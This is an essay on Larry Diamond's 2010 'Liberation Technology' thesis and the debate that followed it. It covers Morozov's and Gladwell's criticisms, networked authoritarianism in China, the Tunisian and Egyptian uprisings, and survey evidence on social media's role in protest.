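# Larry Diamond's "Liberation Technology" thesis and early optimism about digital tools

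## 2010: Diamond's essay, its claims and its caveats

Liberation technology is information and communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom. In practice it means computers, the internet, mobile phones and the applications that run on them. The American political sociologist Larry Diamond made the case for it in *Liberation Technology*, an essay in the July 2010 issue of the Journal of Democracy, which he had co-founded. He argued that these tools help citizens get independent news, expose abuses and organise against authoritarian governments. He also warned that those governments were learning to use the same tools, and he expected politics to decide which side prevailed.

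Diamond, a scholar of democracy, directed the Center on Democracy, Development, and the Rule of Law (CDDRL) at Stanford University. In 2009 he founded the Program on Liberation Technology there with Joshua Cohen, a professor of political science, and Terry Winograd, a professor of computer science. The phrase was already in use in December 2008, when Cohen spoke at CDDRL's *Liberation Technology Workshop* (2008). Companys (2010) announced the program to a wider public in *Program on Liberation Technology at Stanford University*, and gave its purpose as understanding "how (and to what extent)" digital tools were enabling citizens to advance freedom and development. So the founders treated the size of the effect as an open question. CDDRL's *Program on Liberation Technology* describes the early work as a study of both how democratic movements used technology and how authoritarian regimes abused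 it.

The public mood was less cautious. On 13 June 2009 Iran's authorities declared that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had won re-election with 62% of the vote, and huge protests followed. Some commentators called them a "Twitter Revolution", after the service for posting short public messages. The Pew Research Center's *Iran and the “Twitter Revolution”* (2009) tracked the five news pages most linked to on Twitter each weekday. In the week of 15 to 19 June, 98% of those links concerned Iran, while traditional news media gave the subject 28% of their space. These figures measure attention, and nobody could say how much of the attention on Twitter came from inside Iran. One of the most-linked pages that week advised sympathisers to set their Twitter location to Tehran to help hide Iranian bloggers.

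The US State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance that would have taken the service offline during the protests in Iran. CBS News commented in *U.S. State Department to Twitter* that the request should "put an end to any debate" about the importance of social media there. In *Obama's Twitter Strategy*, a Brookings Institution op-ed, Kastner (2009) credited Twitter with bringing unprecedented numbers of people into the streets of Tehran and wanted the request to serve as a model for promoting democracy. Time (2009) called the protests Twitter's real moment of the year and mentioned in passing that they had failed.

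On 21 January 2010 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, put the American government behind the idea. Her speech, *Internet Freedom* (2010), added a "freedom to connect" to the four freedoms that Franklin Roosevelt had named in 1941, meaning that governments should not stop people from reaching the internet, websites or each other. She promised money for circumvention tools, software that lets users reach blocked content. But she also cautioned that new technologies on their own "do not take sides", and compared information networks to steel, which can go into hospitals or machine guns. Diamond called the speech historic and quoted from it in his last paragraph.

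### What the term covers

Diamond defines liberation technology by what a technology *can* do, so a mobile phone qualifies even in a country where the police use it to track its owner. Evidence of repression cannot refute this definition, so his argument depends on its claims about what the tools did in particular places.

Radio can also expand freedom, but Diamond singled out digital tools because of how they carry messages. Radio and television send one signal from a few transmitters to a large audience, and a government that controls the transmitters decides what the audience hears. The internet is decentralised, and everyone who receives messages can also send them. A Twitter user could instantly reach hundreds or thousands of followers, and so could act as a reporter, commentator or organiser. Diamond granted that most of this use had nothing to do with politics, but he was interested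 in it because people already had the means to challenge a government if they decided to.

He described three political uses: news, monitoring and protest. (He mentioned economic and medical ones, such as sending crop prices to farmers, and set them aside.)

### News: Malaysiakini

Diamond thought digital tools can widen the public sphere, where citizens get news and debate public affairs outside state control, well before any mass protest. His main example was Malaysia, where the state and the ruling coalition, Barisan Nasional, dominated print and broadcasting. Two journalists, Steven Gan and Premesh Chandran, launched the online newspaper Malaysiakini in November 1999 with about US$9,000 of their own money, a tiny fraction of what a printed paper would have cost. They quickly became known for revealing that an establishment newspaper had cropped the jailed opposition leader, Anwar Ibrahim,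 out of a group photograph. Internet access rose from 15% of Malaysians in 2000 to 66% in 2009, and Malaysiakini's readership grew with it. By July 2008 it was the country's most visited news site, with about 2.5 million visitors a month, though it still had trouble covering its costs.

In the March 2008 election, Malaysia's ruling coalition, Barisan Nasional, lost its two-thirds majority in parliament for the first time since independence. Diamond gave online journalism some of the credit, because it had weakened the coalition's control of the media and documented police abuse of demonstrators. But he found it hard to separate this effect from political factors, such as a more united opposition and the blunders of an arrogant government. He wrote that any transition to democracy would come mainly from such factors. The evidence is thinner than his confident account suggests, because the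 account draws heavily, as he notes, on a paper by one of his students. The case also depended on the government leaving the internet relatively free while it controlled other media.

### Monitoring: text messages and maps

Diamond used the term "accountability technology" for these same tools when citizens use them to watch officials and document abuses. The simplest kind runs on text messages. FrontlineSMS, a free program, let organisations send and collect large numbers of texts using only the mobile network, and groups had used it to monitor elections in Nigeria and Ghana. Ushahidi, whose name is Swahili for "testimony", mapped such reports.

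Ushahidi began in Kenya after the disputed election of December 2007, when gangs killed more than 1,100 people, according to Communications of the ACM. The government restricted live news, and mainstream media censored themselves. In *Ushahidi, or ‘testimony’*, the Kenyan blogger Ory Okolloh recalls asking readers to send in reports of violence that the media were leaving out. She soon had more reports than she could handle, and thought of a dedicated website where people could report anonymously, online or by text, and see the incidents on a map. A group of bloggers and developers built it within days. Diamond wrote that it had about 45,000 users in Kenya and listed later deployments, from violence in the Democratic Republic of Congo to elections in India and Mexico.

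These numbers measure how much people used the tool, not whether any official was held to account, and Diamond offers no case of that from Kenya. His clearest example of a consequence comes from Malaysia, where the prime minister had to call for an independent inquiry after a YouTube video showed police forcing a young woman to do squats naked. Patrick Meier worked on Ushahidi, and Diamond was advising his dissertation. Meier (2010), in *Is Ushahidi a Liberation Technology?*, accepted that such tools had served liberation "in some respects", but pointed out that the research consisted largely of qualitative case studies. He was helping to build a global dataset of digital activism to give the whole field better evidence.

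### Protest: Manila, Kyiv, Tehran

Digital mobilisation, the use of phones and online networks to gather people for protest, alarmed authoritarian governments more than any other use of the technology. In January 2001 text messages helped gather tens of thousands of Filipinos at a historic protest site in Manila. The crowd grew to more than a million within four days, and President Joseph Estrada lost power. The writer Howard Rheingold used the term "smart mob" for such a crowd, whose members coordinate fast with little hierarchy or central direction. In Ukraine in late 2004 the online newspaper Ukrainska Pravda covered the government's attempt to steal a presidential election, while text messages helped bring hundreds of thousands of people to Kyiv's Independence Square in freezing weather. The protests forced a new runoff, which the opposition won.

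Diamond gave more space to Iran, where the protesters lost, than to any other protest case. Iranians already had a large online presence before the 2009 election, with more than 60,000 regularly updated blogs and an estimated 600,000 Persian-language Facebook users. When the authorities announced the result, accounts of fraud and calls to demonstrate spread through Twitter, text messages, Facebook and local networking sites. Diamond wrote that supporters of the opposition candidate, Mir Hossein Mousavi, used Twitter to attract tens of thousands of people to a rally in central Tehran on 17 June. Some demonstrations that month apparently drew two to three million people. On 20 June, a 37-second video of the death of a young woman, Neda Agha-Soltan, spread around the world online.

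The government responded with killings, torture and executions. It also slowed the internet to a crawl while officials searched traffic for protest content, and interrogators tortured dissidents for their e-mail passwords. Diamond concluded that the movement showed "both the potential and limits" of the technology, which could not stop bullets and clubs. Still, he argued that the images had alienated many of the regime's supporters, including much of the Shia clergy, and that the internet had linked the opposition at home to Iranians abroad.

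The evidence is stronger for the video, which anyone could watch, than for the claim that Twitter drew the crowd to the rally of 17 June. Diamond gives no source for that claim, and Pew reported the week after the rally that some analysts doubted Twitter's value for organising.

### China: optimists and pessimists

Diamond opened the essay with the death of Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old whom police in Guangzhou, China, stopped in March 2003. He could not produce a temporary living permit, so they sent him to a detention centre. He died in its infirmary three days later, and an autopsy found that he had been brutally beaten. A liberal newspaper, the Southern Metropolis Daily, investigated and published the story on 25 April. Websites copied it, chat rooms filled with outrage, and people posted their own experiences of "custody and repatriation", the rules under which police detained rural migrants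 without permits. An online petition asked the national legislature to re-examine the rules. In June the government announced that it would close all of its detention centres, which numbered more than 800. Observers took this as the first time that peaceful public opinion had forced the Communist state to change a national regulation.

Officials then took revenge by jailing the newspaper's editor, Cheng Yizhong, and three colleagues. Cheng was released without charge but lost his job. The authorities also closed a website about the case set up by Xu Zhiyong, who defended the journalists. In July 2009 they shut down his organisation and arrested him for tax evasion, a charge that Diamond calls politically motivated. An optimist could point to the abolished rules, and a pessimist to the punishment of the people who got them abolished. Diamond concluded that "both perspectives have merit." He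 did not discuss the fact that professional journalists had investigated and checked the story before it spread online.

Charter 08, a manifesto for nineteen democratic and legal reforms in China, followed a similar course. It appeared online on 10 December 2008 with more than 300 signatures from intellectuals and activists. The government moved quickly to suppress all mention of it, but within a month more than 5,000 other people had signed, most of them through blog sites. Officials then closed many of the blogs that had supported it. Diamond was impressed that people with no history of dissent had signed, including some factory workers and farmers. That is a fair point about courage, but there was only about one signature for every 70,000 internet users in China, whose number Diamond put at more than 380 million.

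China's government, unlike Malaysia's, filtered the internet on an enormous scale, using technical means to block websites and content. Diamond counted 50,000 internet police and a quarter of a million people paid to post comments favourable to the party. Most observers thought no independent public sphere could grow under such control. Diamond called this "only part of the story", because there was too much traffic for the state to read and young users kept finding ways round the censors. He cited Rebecca MacKinnon's study of fifteen Chinese blog services, which found that censorship varied widely between them and that a good deal of politically sensitive writing survived.

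### The caveats

Early in the essay, Diamond discussed two older technologies. The printing press laid the ground for the Renaissance, the Reformation and eventually modern democracy, but it also helped centralised states to grow and prompted censorship. People hailed the telegraph as an instrument of peace, but the bloodiest century in history followed. Diamond borrowed the terms "technological utopianism" and "chronocentricity" (the conceit that one's own generation stands at the turning point of history) from Tom Standage's history of the telegraph to describe this kind of mistake. He admitted that enthusiasts of liberation technology could be accused of both.

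Other limits were practical. More than three dozen states filtered the internet or denied their citizens access altogether. Some circumvention tools had to be installed, which ruled them out in internet cafés, and the filters blocked many of the web-based ones. Most tools took some technical skill, and not all of them hid the user's identity, which was a serious problem where a state company ran the connection. A government that controls the providers can also order an internet shutdown, deliberately cutting or severely slowing service, as Burma's did in 2007.

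Diamond also blamed Western companies, and named Nokia Siemens as a seller of surveillance and filtering technology to dictatorships like Iran's. The surveillance sales are well documented. The firm had supplied equipment that the Iranian authorities used to track down dissidents, and a month before the essay came out, a company executive told members of the European Parliament that it shared the blame, according to EUobserver's *EU company admits blame for sale of phone-snooping gadgets to Iran* (2010). The German broadcaster DW reports that the firm supplied interception capability for two mobile operators and a monitoring centre for one of them. The filtering claim is doubtful, because Nokia Siemens Networks denied providing any web censorship or internet filtering in *Provision of Lawful Intercept capability in Iran*, and EUobserver amended its article to make clear that the technology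 had only tracked calls and texts.

Diamond also wrote of problems in free countries: hate-mongering, terrorism, digital crime and an "echo chamber" in which like-minded people egg each other on. He called these real challenges, gave them one paragraph, and then said the overriding problem was still freedom of access.

Diamond ends the essay by leaving the outcome to "people, organizations, and governments". Even the essay's boldest claim, that innovative citizens who improve these tools and use them better "can bring authoritarianism down", depends on what citizens do. Meier called that claim bold but agreed about the priorities. Meier thought organisational structure would matter most, and that rigid hierarchies would adapt more slowly than decentralised movements.

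### Policy requests and predictions

Diamond's requests to rich democracies follow from his ranking of the problems. He wanted them to fund circumvention tools and subsidise their distribution, and to improve encryption so that people under authoritarian rule could communicate safely. He hoped for cheaper satellite access that would bypass national networks. He also asked them to ban exports of advanced filtering and surveillance technology to repressive states, to back Western companies when dictatorships demanded their users' data, and to defend arrested bloggers, activists and journalists.

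Much of this was already under discussion. Clinton had promised support for circumvention tools in January, and in February the European Parliament's *Resolution on Iran* (2010) had called for a ban on exporting surveillance technology to countries such as Iran. The proposed ban was contentious. EUobserver reported that a European Commission official rejected legal restrictions on European companies and preferred voluntary agreements. The official was speaking at a parliamentary hearing on human rights and new information technologies, where the Nokia Siemens executive also spoke.

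The essay also contains three claims that a reader can check against events:

1. Malaysia was "possibly closer to a democratic breakthrough" than at any time in four decades. Diamond attached no date, and he said in advance that the causes would be mainly political, so a breakthrough alone would not show that online news had produced it.
2. The internet had given Iranians the awareness and the capacity to mobilise "that will eventually bring down autocracy in Iran." There is no "may" in the sentence, but no deadline either. Diamond said only that the timing would depend in part on how freely and securely Iranians could communicate online.
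3. Since Manila in 2001, liberation technology had been "instrumental in virtually all of the instances" in which people turned out en masse for democracy or political reform. This is a claim about the past decade, though later protests can test it too.

The third claim is the vaguest, because Diamond never says what "instrumental" requires. His list includes Burma's Saffron Revolution of 2007, yet he writes that digital technology did little directly to mobilise those protests and mattered mainly for showing them to the world. He also listed only protests that took place. To test whether phones and networks make mass protest more likely, one would also have to examine countries where people had them but did not protest.

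## 2010 to 2012: the critics, the Arab uprisings and the edited book

The best-known critics of liberation technology were mostly arguing against a cruder idea than Diamond's. The writer Evgeny Morozov began his criticism before Diamond's essay came out, with *Texting Toward Utopia* (Boston Review, 2009). He argued against technological determinism, in this case the belief that the internet would spread democracy more or less by itself. Ronald Reagan had predicted in 1989 that "the David of the microchip" would bring down totalitarianism, and ten years later George W. Bush asked people to imagine how freedom would spread if the internet took hold in China.

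Diamond did not believe this, but some of Morozov's points apply to him anyway. Morozov agreed that the internet makes organising cheaper and faster, but doubted that it makes people want to act. He thought young Chinese with an open connection might well download *The Sopranos* instead of an Amnesty International report, and noted that East Germans who could watch West German television had opposed their government less than those who could not. Diamond conceded that most young Chinese users were apolitical, but thought they enjoyed small acts of defiance. His example was the "grass mud horse", a cartoon animal whose Chinese name is an obscene pun. Bloggers used it to mock the censors, which shows that people were irritated but is little evidence that they would take a risk.

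Morozov also objected to calling the crowds in Ukraine's 2004 Orange Revolution a "smart mob". He quoted a Harvard paper on the opposition's youth movement, Pora, which had 150 mobile groups, 72 regional centres and more than 30,000 registered participants by September of that year. Many of the text messages therefore went out through an existing organisation. Morozov added that the democratic opposition had received millions of dollars. Diamond mentions neither Pora nor the money in his account of Kyiv.

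Morozov's book *The Net Delusion* came out in January 2011, the month Tunisia's president fled. In it he criticises cyber-utopianism, the belief that online communication favours the oppressed, held without attention to its drawbacks. He also criticises internet-centrism, the habit of starting from the tool and asking what it can do for democracy instead of starting from the country. Diamond had written about surveillance, torture to obtain passwords and jailed editors, so the charge of utopianism does not fit him. Internet-centrism is a fairer criticism of his policy requests, because most of them concern technology and they hardly vary from one dictatorship to another.

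### Gladwell and Shirky

Malcolm Gladwell objected in The New Yorker in October 2010 that risky activism depends on strong ties, whereas Facebook and Twitter mostly connect acquaintances. His article opened with four Black students, close friends, who sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960. The sociologist Doug McAdam had found that volunteers for a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964 were more likely to go through with it if they had close friends in the campaign. Gladwell thought the weak ties between acquaintances were good for spreading news and for getting people to do things that require little sacrifice. He also thought that networks without leaders have trouble setting goals and keeping to a strategy.

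Diamond credited digital tools mainly with spreading word of what had happened and where to go, which weak ties do well. He had not claimed that Twitter makes anyone brave. Diamond and Meier did disagree with Gladwell about hierarchy. They saw the lack of central direction as a strength, while he expected leaderless movements to drift. The case of Ukraine supports Gladwell on this point because of the youth movement Pora.

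Clay Shirky, whose *Here Comes Everybody* (2008) described how the internet lets people organise without formal organisations, answered the sceptics in *Foreign Affairs* early in 2011. He accepted that clicking achieves little for people who barely care, but did not think this showed what committed people could do with the same tools. He thought social media mattered because they strengthen civil society and the public sphere over years or decades, as people get used to discussing politics and acting together. He therefore wanted the US government to defend the general freedom to communicate and worry less about tools for getting past particular firewalls.

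Diamond took a similarly long view of Malaysiakini, but Shirky's advice conflicts with Diamond's first policy request, funding for circumvention tools. Shirky's argument is also hard to test, because if the effect may take decades, no failed protest counts against it. The same is true of Diamond's prediction that autocracy in Iran would fall, since he gave no date for it.

### The conference and the book

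A week after Gladwell's article, the Program on Liberation Technology held its first conference at Stanford, on 11 and 12 October 2010. CDDRL's *Can information technology transform authoritarian regimes?* reports that more than 35 activists, scholars and practitioners attended, including people working on Iran, China, the Arab world, North Korea and Cuba. The technology entrepreneur Steve Kahng supported the conference, and Google and the Bradley Foundation supported the program as a whole. The organisers planned to publish the papers as a book in autumn 2011.

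The Arab Spring, a wave of uprisings in Arab countries, began in Tunisia in December 2010. Diamond and Marc Plattner's edited book, *Liberation Technology: Social Media and the Struggle for Democracy*, appeared in 2012. Its eleven chapters are arranged in four parts: the general debate, China, the Middle East and policy. Several chapters had already run in the Journal of Democracy, some of them before the uprisings. The journal printed three in April 2011 and announced them on its cover as "Liberation Technology?", with a question mark that the book's title omits.

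According to a 2013 review by Margot Buchanan of the University of Stirling, Diamond admits in his introduction that the term "liberation technology" has been criticized, but he keeps it. He points to cases of unrest in which the internet, blogs, social media and mobile phones had played a crucial role. Keeping the term fit his broad 2010 definition, though some of his contributors thought the term itself was the problem.

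### Why "liberation versus control" is a false choice

Ronald Deibert and Rafal Rohozinski founded the OpenNet Initiative, a research consortium that tracks internet filtering. *Liberation vs. Control* (Deibert and Rohozinski, 2010) cites Diamond's essay for the idea of technologies of liberation but argues against sorting technologies this way at all. People want to be free of different things. A young man in a poor, authoritarian country who writes malicious software may be escaping poverty, which the paper calls "itself a form of liberation". Methods also pass from one use to another. The spies who hacked the Dalai Lama's offices used tools from ordinary cybercrime. And private companies own most of the network, so a commercial decision about where to store data can endanger a dissident.

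They add that reporters like stories about liberal movements and repeat them without much checking, while al-Qaeda's supporters organise online just as inventively. This is a fair complaint about Diamond's essay, where nearly all the examples are liberal or democratic movements and terrorism appears only in a list.

Diamond had described a technological race between people who get round filters and governments that improve them. Deibert and Rohozinski thought this missed much of what governments were doing. Some governments used the law. Lebanon arrested three Facebook users under rarely used defamation rules, and Venezuela arrested people for posts about banks under a banking law against "false information". Others passed the policing to companies. Skype's Chinese partner secretly logged the chats of democracy activists, and outsiders found out only because the partner had secured its servers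 badly. Governments could also have a website knocked offline for a few days around an election and blame a technical fault. The OpenNet Initiative documented this in Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. Hackers who considered themselves patriots attacked critics, sometimes with quiet official encouragement. Activists, who could be careless, were also targeted with malicious software. Reporters Without Borders once unknowingly passed on a link to an infected page posing as a petition for a jailed Tibetan.

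Circumvention tools help with none of these. Deibert and Rohozinski warned against "silver bullets" but did not reject such tools. They wanted any support for the tools to be part of a political strategy.

Morozov (2011) extended this argument in *Whither Internet Control?* by distinguishing technological control, such as a filter that blocks certain words, from sociopolitical control, such as a law that makes blogging platforms screen every post. If engineers defeat the filters, a government may turn to sociopolitical control and jail bloggers whose blogs it can't easily censor. The success of liberation technology would then have made things worse.

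This is a conjecture, and Morozov says that scholars know little about what determines the mix. Rebecca MacKinnon reports in the book that arrests and indictments for "endangering state security" more than doubled in China in 2008, while the filters were running as usual. Governments can jail people and censor them at the same time, so better tools need not have caused the arrests.

Morozov is more convincing when he argues that control was taking fewer resources. Saudi citizens reported about 1,200 offensive links a day to a censorship office that had only 25 employees in 2008. In Thailand, a website for reporting insults to the monarchy led the government to block 5,000 links in the site's first 24 hours. Morozov also expected censorship to be tailored to individuals, as online advertising already was. A banker whose friends were all bankers might read whatever she liked, while someone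 linked to five known activists could open only government websites. Such a system would combine artificial intelligence with analysis of people's social networks, and would harm the economy less than blocking sites for everyone.

### China: Xiao and MacKinnon

The two chapters on China describe the same censors but come to nearly opposite conclusions. Xiao Qiang, founder of the news site China Digital Times, is the more hopeful. In *A Batalha pela Internet*, the Portuguese edition of his chapter, Xiao (2012) tells how the blogger Lian Yue began warning the people of Xiamen in March 2007 about a planned chemical plant. Officials deleted posts against the plant from servers in their own city and province, but Lian's blog was on a server in another province and stayed up. The warnings spread by e-mail and text message, and several thousand people protested outside the city hall. Six months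 later, after two public hearings, the city decided to move the plant.

A senior manager at one of China's largest web portals told Xiao that propaganda officials sent instructions at least three times a day. But the censors worked for many different offices, and the number of users and connections kept growing. According to the abstract in Diamond's journal, Xiao thought online activism was gradually undermining the values that make people comply with party rule.

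MacKinnon, a co-founder of the citizen-media network Global Voices, thought the Chinese Communist Party had adapted to the internet much better than Westerners realised. In her paper for the Stanford conference, *Networked Authoritarianism in China and Beyond*, MacKinnon (2010) coined the term "networked authoritarianism" for one-party rule that permits much online discussion while keeping control of it.

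The Chinese Communist Party wants people online because the economy needs it. It lets them argue about many of the country's problems, and officials read what they write. Complaints occasionally get results, so people feel freer and better heard than before. Meanwhile, the government holds internet companies liable for everything their users post. A company that censors too little can lose its licence, so the large ones have censorship departments. An editor at the portal Sina described round-the-clock checks and daily meetings about the latest orders. The "Great Firewall", which gets most of the attention abroad, blocks only websites hosted outside China. After ethnic riots in July 2009, the government cut off the internet in all of Xinjiang for six months. Officials use paid commentators to steer the remaining discussion, and they invite suggestions through official websites. Anyone who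 tries to organise an opposition faces censorship, intimidation or prison, and the party controls the courts. Most Chinese people hear little about the arrests, so they see less need for rapid change.

The last step is the weakest. MacKinnon supports it by citing an American television crew that showed students in Beijing the famous photograph of a man standing in front of a tank in 1989. Most did not recognise it. But the crew asked only a few students on a few campuses, and some may not have wanted to admit in front of a foreign camera that they recognised it.

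The most useful idea she brings to the Chinese cases is the political scientist Yongnian Zheng's distinction between "voice" and "exit". Voice means asking the government to fix something, which often works because reformist officials can use public anger against their rivals. Exit means challenging one-party rule itself or demanding independence for a region, which unites all factions in opposition. The distinction fits Diamond's two main Chinese examples well. The government closed the detention centres after the outcry over Sun Zhigang's death, an example of voice, but crushed Charter 08, an example of exit.

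The Xiamen protest was also an example of voice, since the protesters wanted a factory moved and the official news agency praised the outcome. Xiao's leading case is therefore what MacKinnon's theory predicts, and it cannot settle which of them is right. A better test would be whether people who win such local fights go on to form lasting independent organisations, and MacKinnon reports that by 2010 nobody had built a viable opposition. She did not think this refuted Diamond, whose last sentence she quotes with approval. She was arguing against people like the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof, who wrote in 2005 that China's leaders were digging the party's grave by giving people broadband.

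### Tunisia in six phases

Philip Howard and Muzammil Hussain wrote the chapter on Tunisia and Egypt while the uprisings were still going on. Howard and Hussain (2011), in *Digital Media and the Arab Spring*, an early version from May of that year, divided events into "five or perhaps six" phases. Tunisia shows how the sequence goes:

1. **Preparation.** Activists find each other online and agree on their grievances. Tunisian bloggers had done most of the country's investigative reporting for years. One video showed the presidential jet at airports near Europe's exclusive shopping destinations and asked who was using it.
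2. **Ignition.** People learn online of an outrage that state media ignore. On 17 December 2010 Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor in Sidi Bouzid, set himself on fire after officials rejected his appeals against a small fine and security officers beat him. Blogs and text messages spread the news.
3. **Street protest.** The government tried to block Facebook and video sites, so organisers switched to text messages. Fewer than 20% of Tunisians actively used social media, but almost everyone had access to a mobile phone.
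4. **International buy-in.** Foreign media, governments and emigrants get involved. Al Jazeera broadcast videos that a 29-year-old interior designer had posted on Facebook, and hackers abroad attacked the government's websites.
5. **Climax.** The government suppresses or appeases the protesters, gives way, or fights on into stalemate or civil war. Tunisia's president, Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, fled to Saudi Arabia on 14 January 2011.
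6. **Information warfare.** In some countries, including Tunisia, the remaining players then compete to control the story of the revolution.

The sequence is useful as a description, but its fifth phase covers every possible outcome, so it cannot be used to predict which protests will succeed. Howard and Hussain also call digital media the "one consistent component" across the uprisings. A factor common to all of them does not explain well why Ben Ali was gone within a month while the protests in Bahrain and Syria had reached a bloody stalemate. Howard and Hussain argue that discontent had never been enough until phones and the web spread through the region. But phones had been spreading since about 2000, so this does not explain why the uprisings began when they did.

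They also listed unemployment, inequality and a large young population as causes, and suggested that digital media worked in combination with the strength of the opposition and the government's ability to buy off opposition leaders. They thought it premature to speak of a wave of democratisation. The abstract of the journal version, *The Upheavals in Egypt and Tunisia* (2011), adds that authoritarian governments eventually made social media part of their own counter-insurgency.

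Howard and Hussain's account of Tunisia also complicates Gladwell's argument. News of Bouazizi travelled first through networks of family and friends, who realised that they had grievances in common. Howard and Hussain call this realisation "cognitive liberation", a term they take from McAdam, the sociologist Gladwell also relied on. Gladwell had been thinking of acquaintances on Facebook and Twitter, but a mobile phone mostly holds the numbers of people its owner knows well. If strong ties get people into the street, text messages can spread the call to protest among family and close friends.

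### Iran and the tools

Mehdi Yahyanejad and Elham Gheytanchi wrote the book's chapter on Iran's Green Movement. Yahyanejad founded Balatarin, one of the Persian-language sites where, according to Diamond, calls to demonstrate spread in 2009. The Iran paper at the Stanford conference was about using the internet to mobilise people around the 2009 election, and Iranian participants also described their government's online propaganda.

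Other contributors describe the government's side. Deibert and Rohozinski note that the Revolutionary Guard, the regime's own military force, owned the main internet provider. During demonstrations, internet service sometimes went down completely, in some cases only in certain neighbourhoods. In late 2009 a group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army took over Twitter's home page and several opposition sites, though nobody established a formal link between the group and the state.

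Morozov describes Haystack, a circumvention tool that American activists made especially for Iranian dissidents. Tor, a general tool for anonymous browsing, has many users who only want pornography, and a dissident can hide among them. Anyone using Haystack was presumably a dissident, which gave the Iranian government a strong reason to watch its users. Haystack shut down in September 2010, after it proved less reliable than its makers had claimed. The case is awkward for Diamond, who wanted more tools to reach people quickly, because a bad tool can expose the people who trust it.

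The chapters on particular tools are more hopeful. Walid Al-Saqaf writes about alkasir, a program that opens blocked political news sites and blogs. CDDRL reported that the program had widened access to such sites in China, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Yemen, though this doesn't show what people did after reading them. Meier returns to Ushahidi. In 2010 Meier had called the contest with governments a game of cat and mouse in which each side adopts the other's technology, and had suggested that protest movements go on the offensive, for instance by jamming state propaganda on radio and television. Daniel Calingaert of Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, closes the book with a chapter on policy. At the conference he had warned that Washington might put other political and commercial interests before internet freedom. A Google executive at the conference said that no other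 company had followed Google in ending its operations in China.

### The publisher's description and Mejias's objection

The description of Diamond and Plattner's book on the journal's website reflects little of this disagreement. It says that a "grainy cell phone video" of the street vendor Bouazizi's self-immolation helped spark the protests in Tunisia, and that Egypt's "Facebook revolution" forced its rulers "out of power and into exile." But President Hosni Mubarak stayed in Egypt and stood trial there. Howard and Hussain correctly report that Ben Ali went into exile, and the pictures they mention show Bouazizi in hospital, not his self-immolation. The description adds that China and Iran used the same technology just as effectively, but it still presents a race between two sides, a picture that Deibert and Rohozinski had called misleading.

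Ulises Mejias, of the State University of New York at Oswego, objected to the language of "liberation technology". He observed that by 2012 few people still thought Twitter and Facebook had started the Arab Spring single-handedly, but the phrase still shaped how people thought about online participation. Mejias (2012) argued that this language leaves out the capitalist market in which the tools operate. Companies own the networks on which people organise, and while these networks may give more people a chance to take part in politics, they also create inequalities.

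The objection applies to Diamond's 2010 essay, which criticises Western companies for selling surveillance equipment but treats Twitter and YouTube simply as tools for citizens to use. It applies less well to the book. Deibert and Rohozinski put private ownership near the centre of their argument and name Google among the companies that had colluded in Chinese censorship, although Google was one of the program's funders. MacKinnon wants human rights groups to take on telecommunications regulation, including in democracies.

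Still, these writers worry mostly about what governments can get companies to do. Mejias asked what the companies' ordinary business does to users, even where the police never ask for anyone's data. Morozov comes closest to that question when he describes how Google and Facebook profit from people sharing more about themselves, but he too is thinking mainly of what secret police could do with that information.

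## 2011 to 2026: what happened next and what studies found

The early debate about liberation technology treated three questions as one: whether digital tools bring people into the street, whether protest then removes the ruler, and whether a democracy follows and lasts. There is now fairly good evidence that phones and social networks help people gather, but much less that they determine who wins. Wide use of them did not save the new democracies in Egypt and Tunisia.

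### Egypt

In June 2010 two policemen killed Khaled Said, a young man from Alexandria. Wael Ghonim, a marketing manager at Google, responded with a Facebook page called "We Are All Khaled Said" and asked a blogger, Abdel Rahman Mansour, to help run it. They kept their names secret. Clarke and Kocak later interviewed Mansour and 32 other activists about the uprising for *Launching Revolution*. Mansour recalled that most of the page's followers were middle-class and had no history in politics. By his count, the page had 250,000 followers at the end of 2010, far more than any Egyptian party or activist group had online.

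That December Ghonim and the 6 April Youth, an activist movement, agreed to call a protest against police abuse on 25 January, the national holiday honouring the police. The Facebook event went up on 14 January, the day Ben Ali fled Tunisia, according to the Cairo Review's *The Revolution Will Be Tweeted*. The organisers soon widened their demands. More than 30,000 people turned out across the country. Earlier protests had rarely drawn more than 1,000, though unions and the Muslim Brotherhood had occasionally drawn far more. By 11 February, when President Hosni Mubarak resigned, the crowds had passed a million.

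Clarke and Kocak explain this growth as a cascade. Most people who dislike a government will protest only after seeing many others do it, so a large first protest matters more than any later one. Activists used Facebook to plan the first protest and recruit for it. On the day, Twitter users reported where the police were and where marchers were heading. The marches in Cairo converged on Tahrir Square, which was not in the original plan.

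The 6 April Youth had learned by then not to rely on Facebook alone. In 2008, a protest they called on Facebook had drawn too few people. Afterwards they invited their online followers to weekly meetings, picked those they trusted and set up cells around the country, with about twenty leaders in Cairo. Gladwell had contrasted the weak ties of Facebook with the strong ties that risky activism needs. These activists used Facebook to find strangers and then got to know them in person.

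Tufekci and Wilson (2012) interviewed protesters for *Social Media and the Decision to Participate in Political Protest*. Their team conducted 1,200 interviews in four days in late February 2011, of which 1,050 were usable. Interviewers began by approaching people around Tahrir Square, but the streets were still violent and people were nervous, so after about 100 interviews they switched to snowball sampling, in which each respondent suggests others.

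About half of the respondents (51%) had used Facebook to communicate about the protests and 13% had used Twitter, against 82% for the telephone and 92% for satellite television. Asked how they first heard of the protests, 48% named a face-to-face conversation and 28% named Facebook. Hardly anyone named Twitter. (Clarke and Kocak give nearly the reverse from the same survey, with 48% for Facebook and 31% for face-to-face contact. It is unclear why, and the original figures seem the safer ones to use.)

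People who used Facebook or Twitter to communicate about the protests had about 1.4 times the odds of having gone on the first day. Tufekci and Wilson conclude from such results that social media was crucial, but the survey can't support a claim that strong. It included only protesters, so it can be used to compare those who came early with those who came later, but not with people who stayed at home. Committed activists may also both follow politics on Twitter and turn up first, without one causing the other. Tufekci and Wilson do acknowledge that nobody can know how representative the sample was.

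In June 2011, the political scientist Marc Lynch had warned in *After Egypt* that it was "surprisingly difficult to demonstrate rigorously" that new media had caused any of the outcomes people credited to them. The Egyptian protest took place on a holiday, which was an obvious date, the organisers used mosques as gathering points, and Al Jazeera broadcast events to the whole region. Egypt's government shut down almost the entire internet for about five days, from 28 January to 2 February, without noticeably weakening the protests.

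The shutdown is good evidence that the crowds no longer needed the internet by then. It is weaker evidence about 25 January, because Facebook had already helped bring protesters out that day. Clarke and Kocak limit their claim to that first day and don't claim that the uprising depended on social media. They also mention Navid Hassanpour's argument that the disruption may have helped scatter the protests into many neighbourhoods, where they were harder to police.

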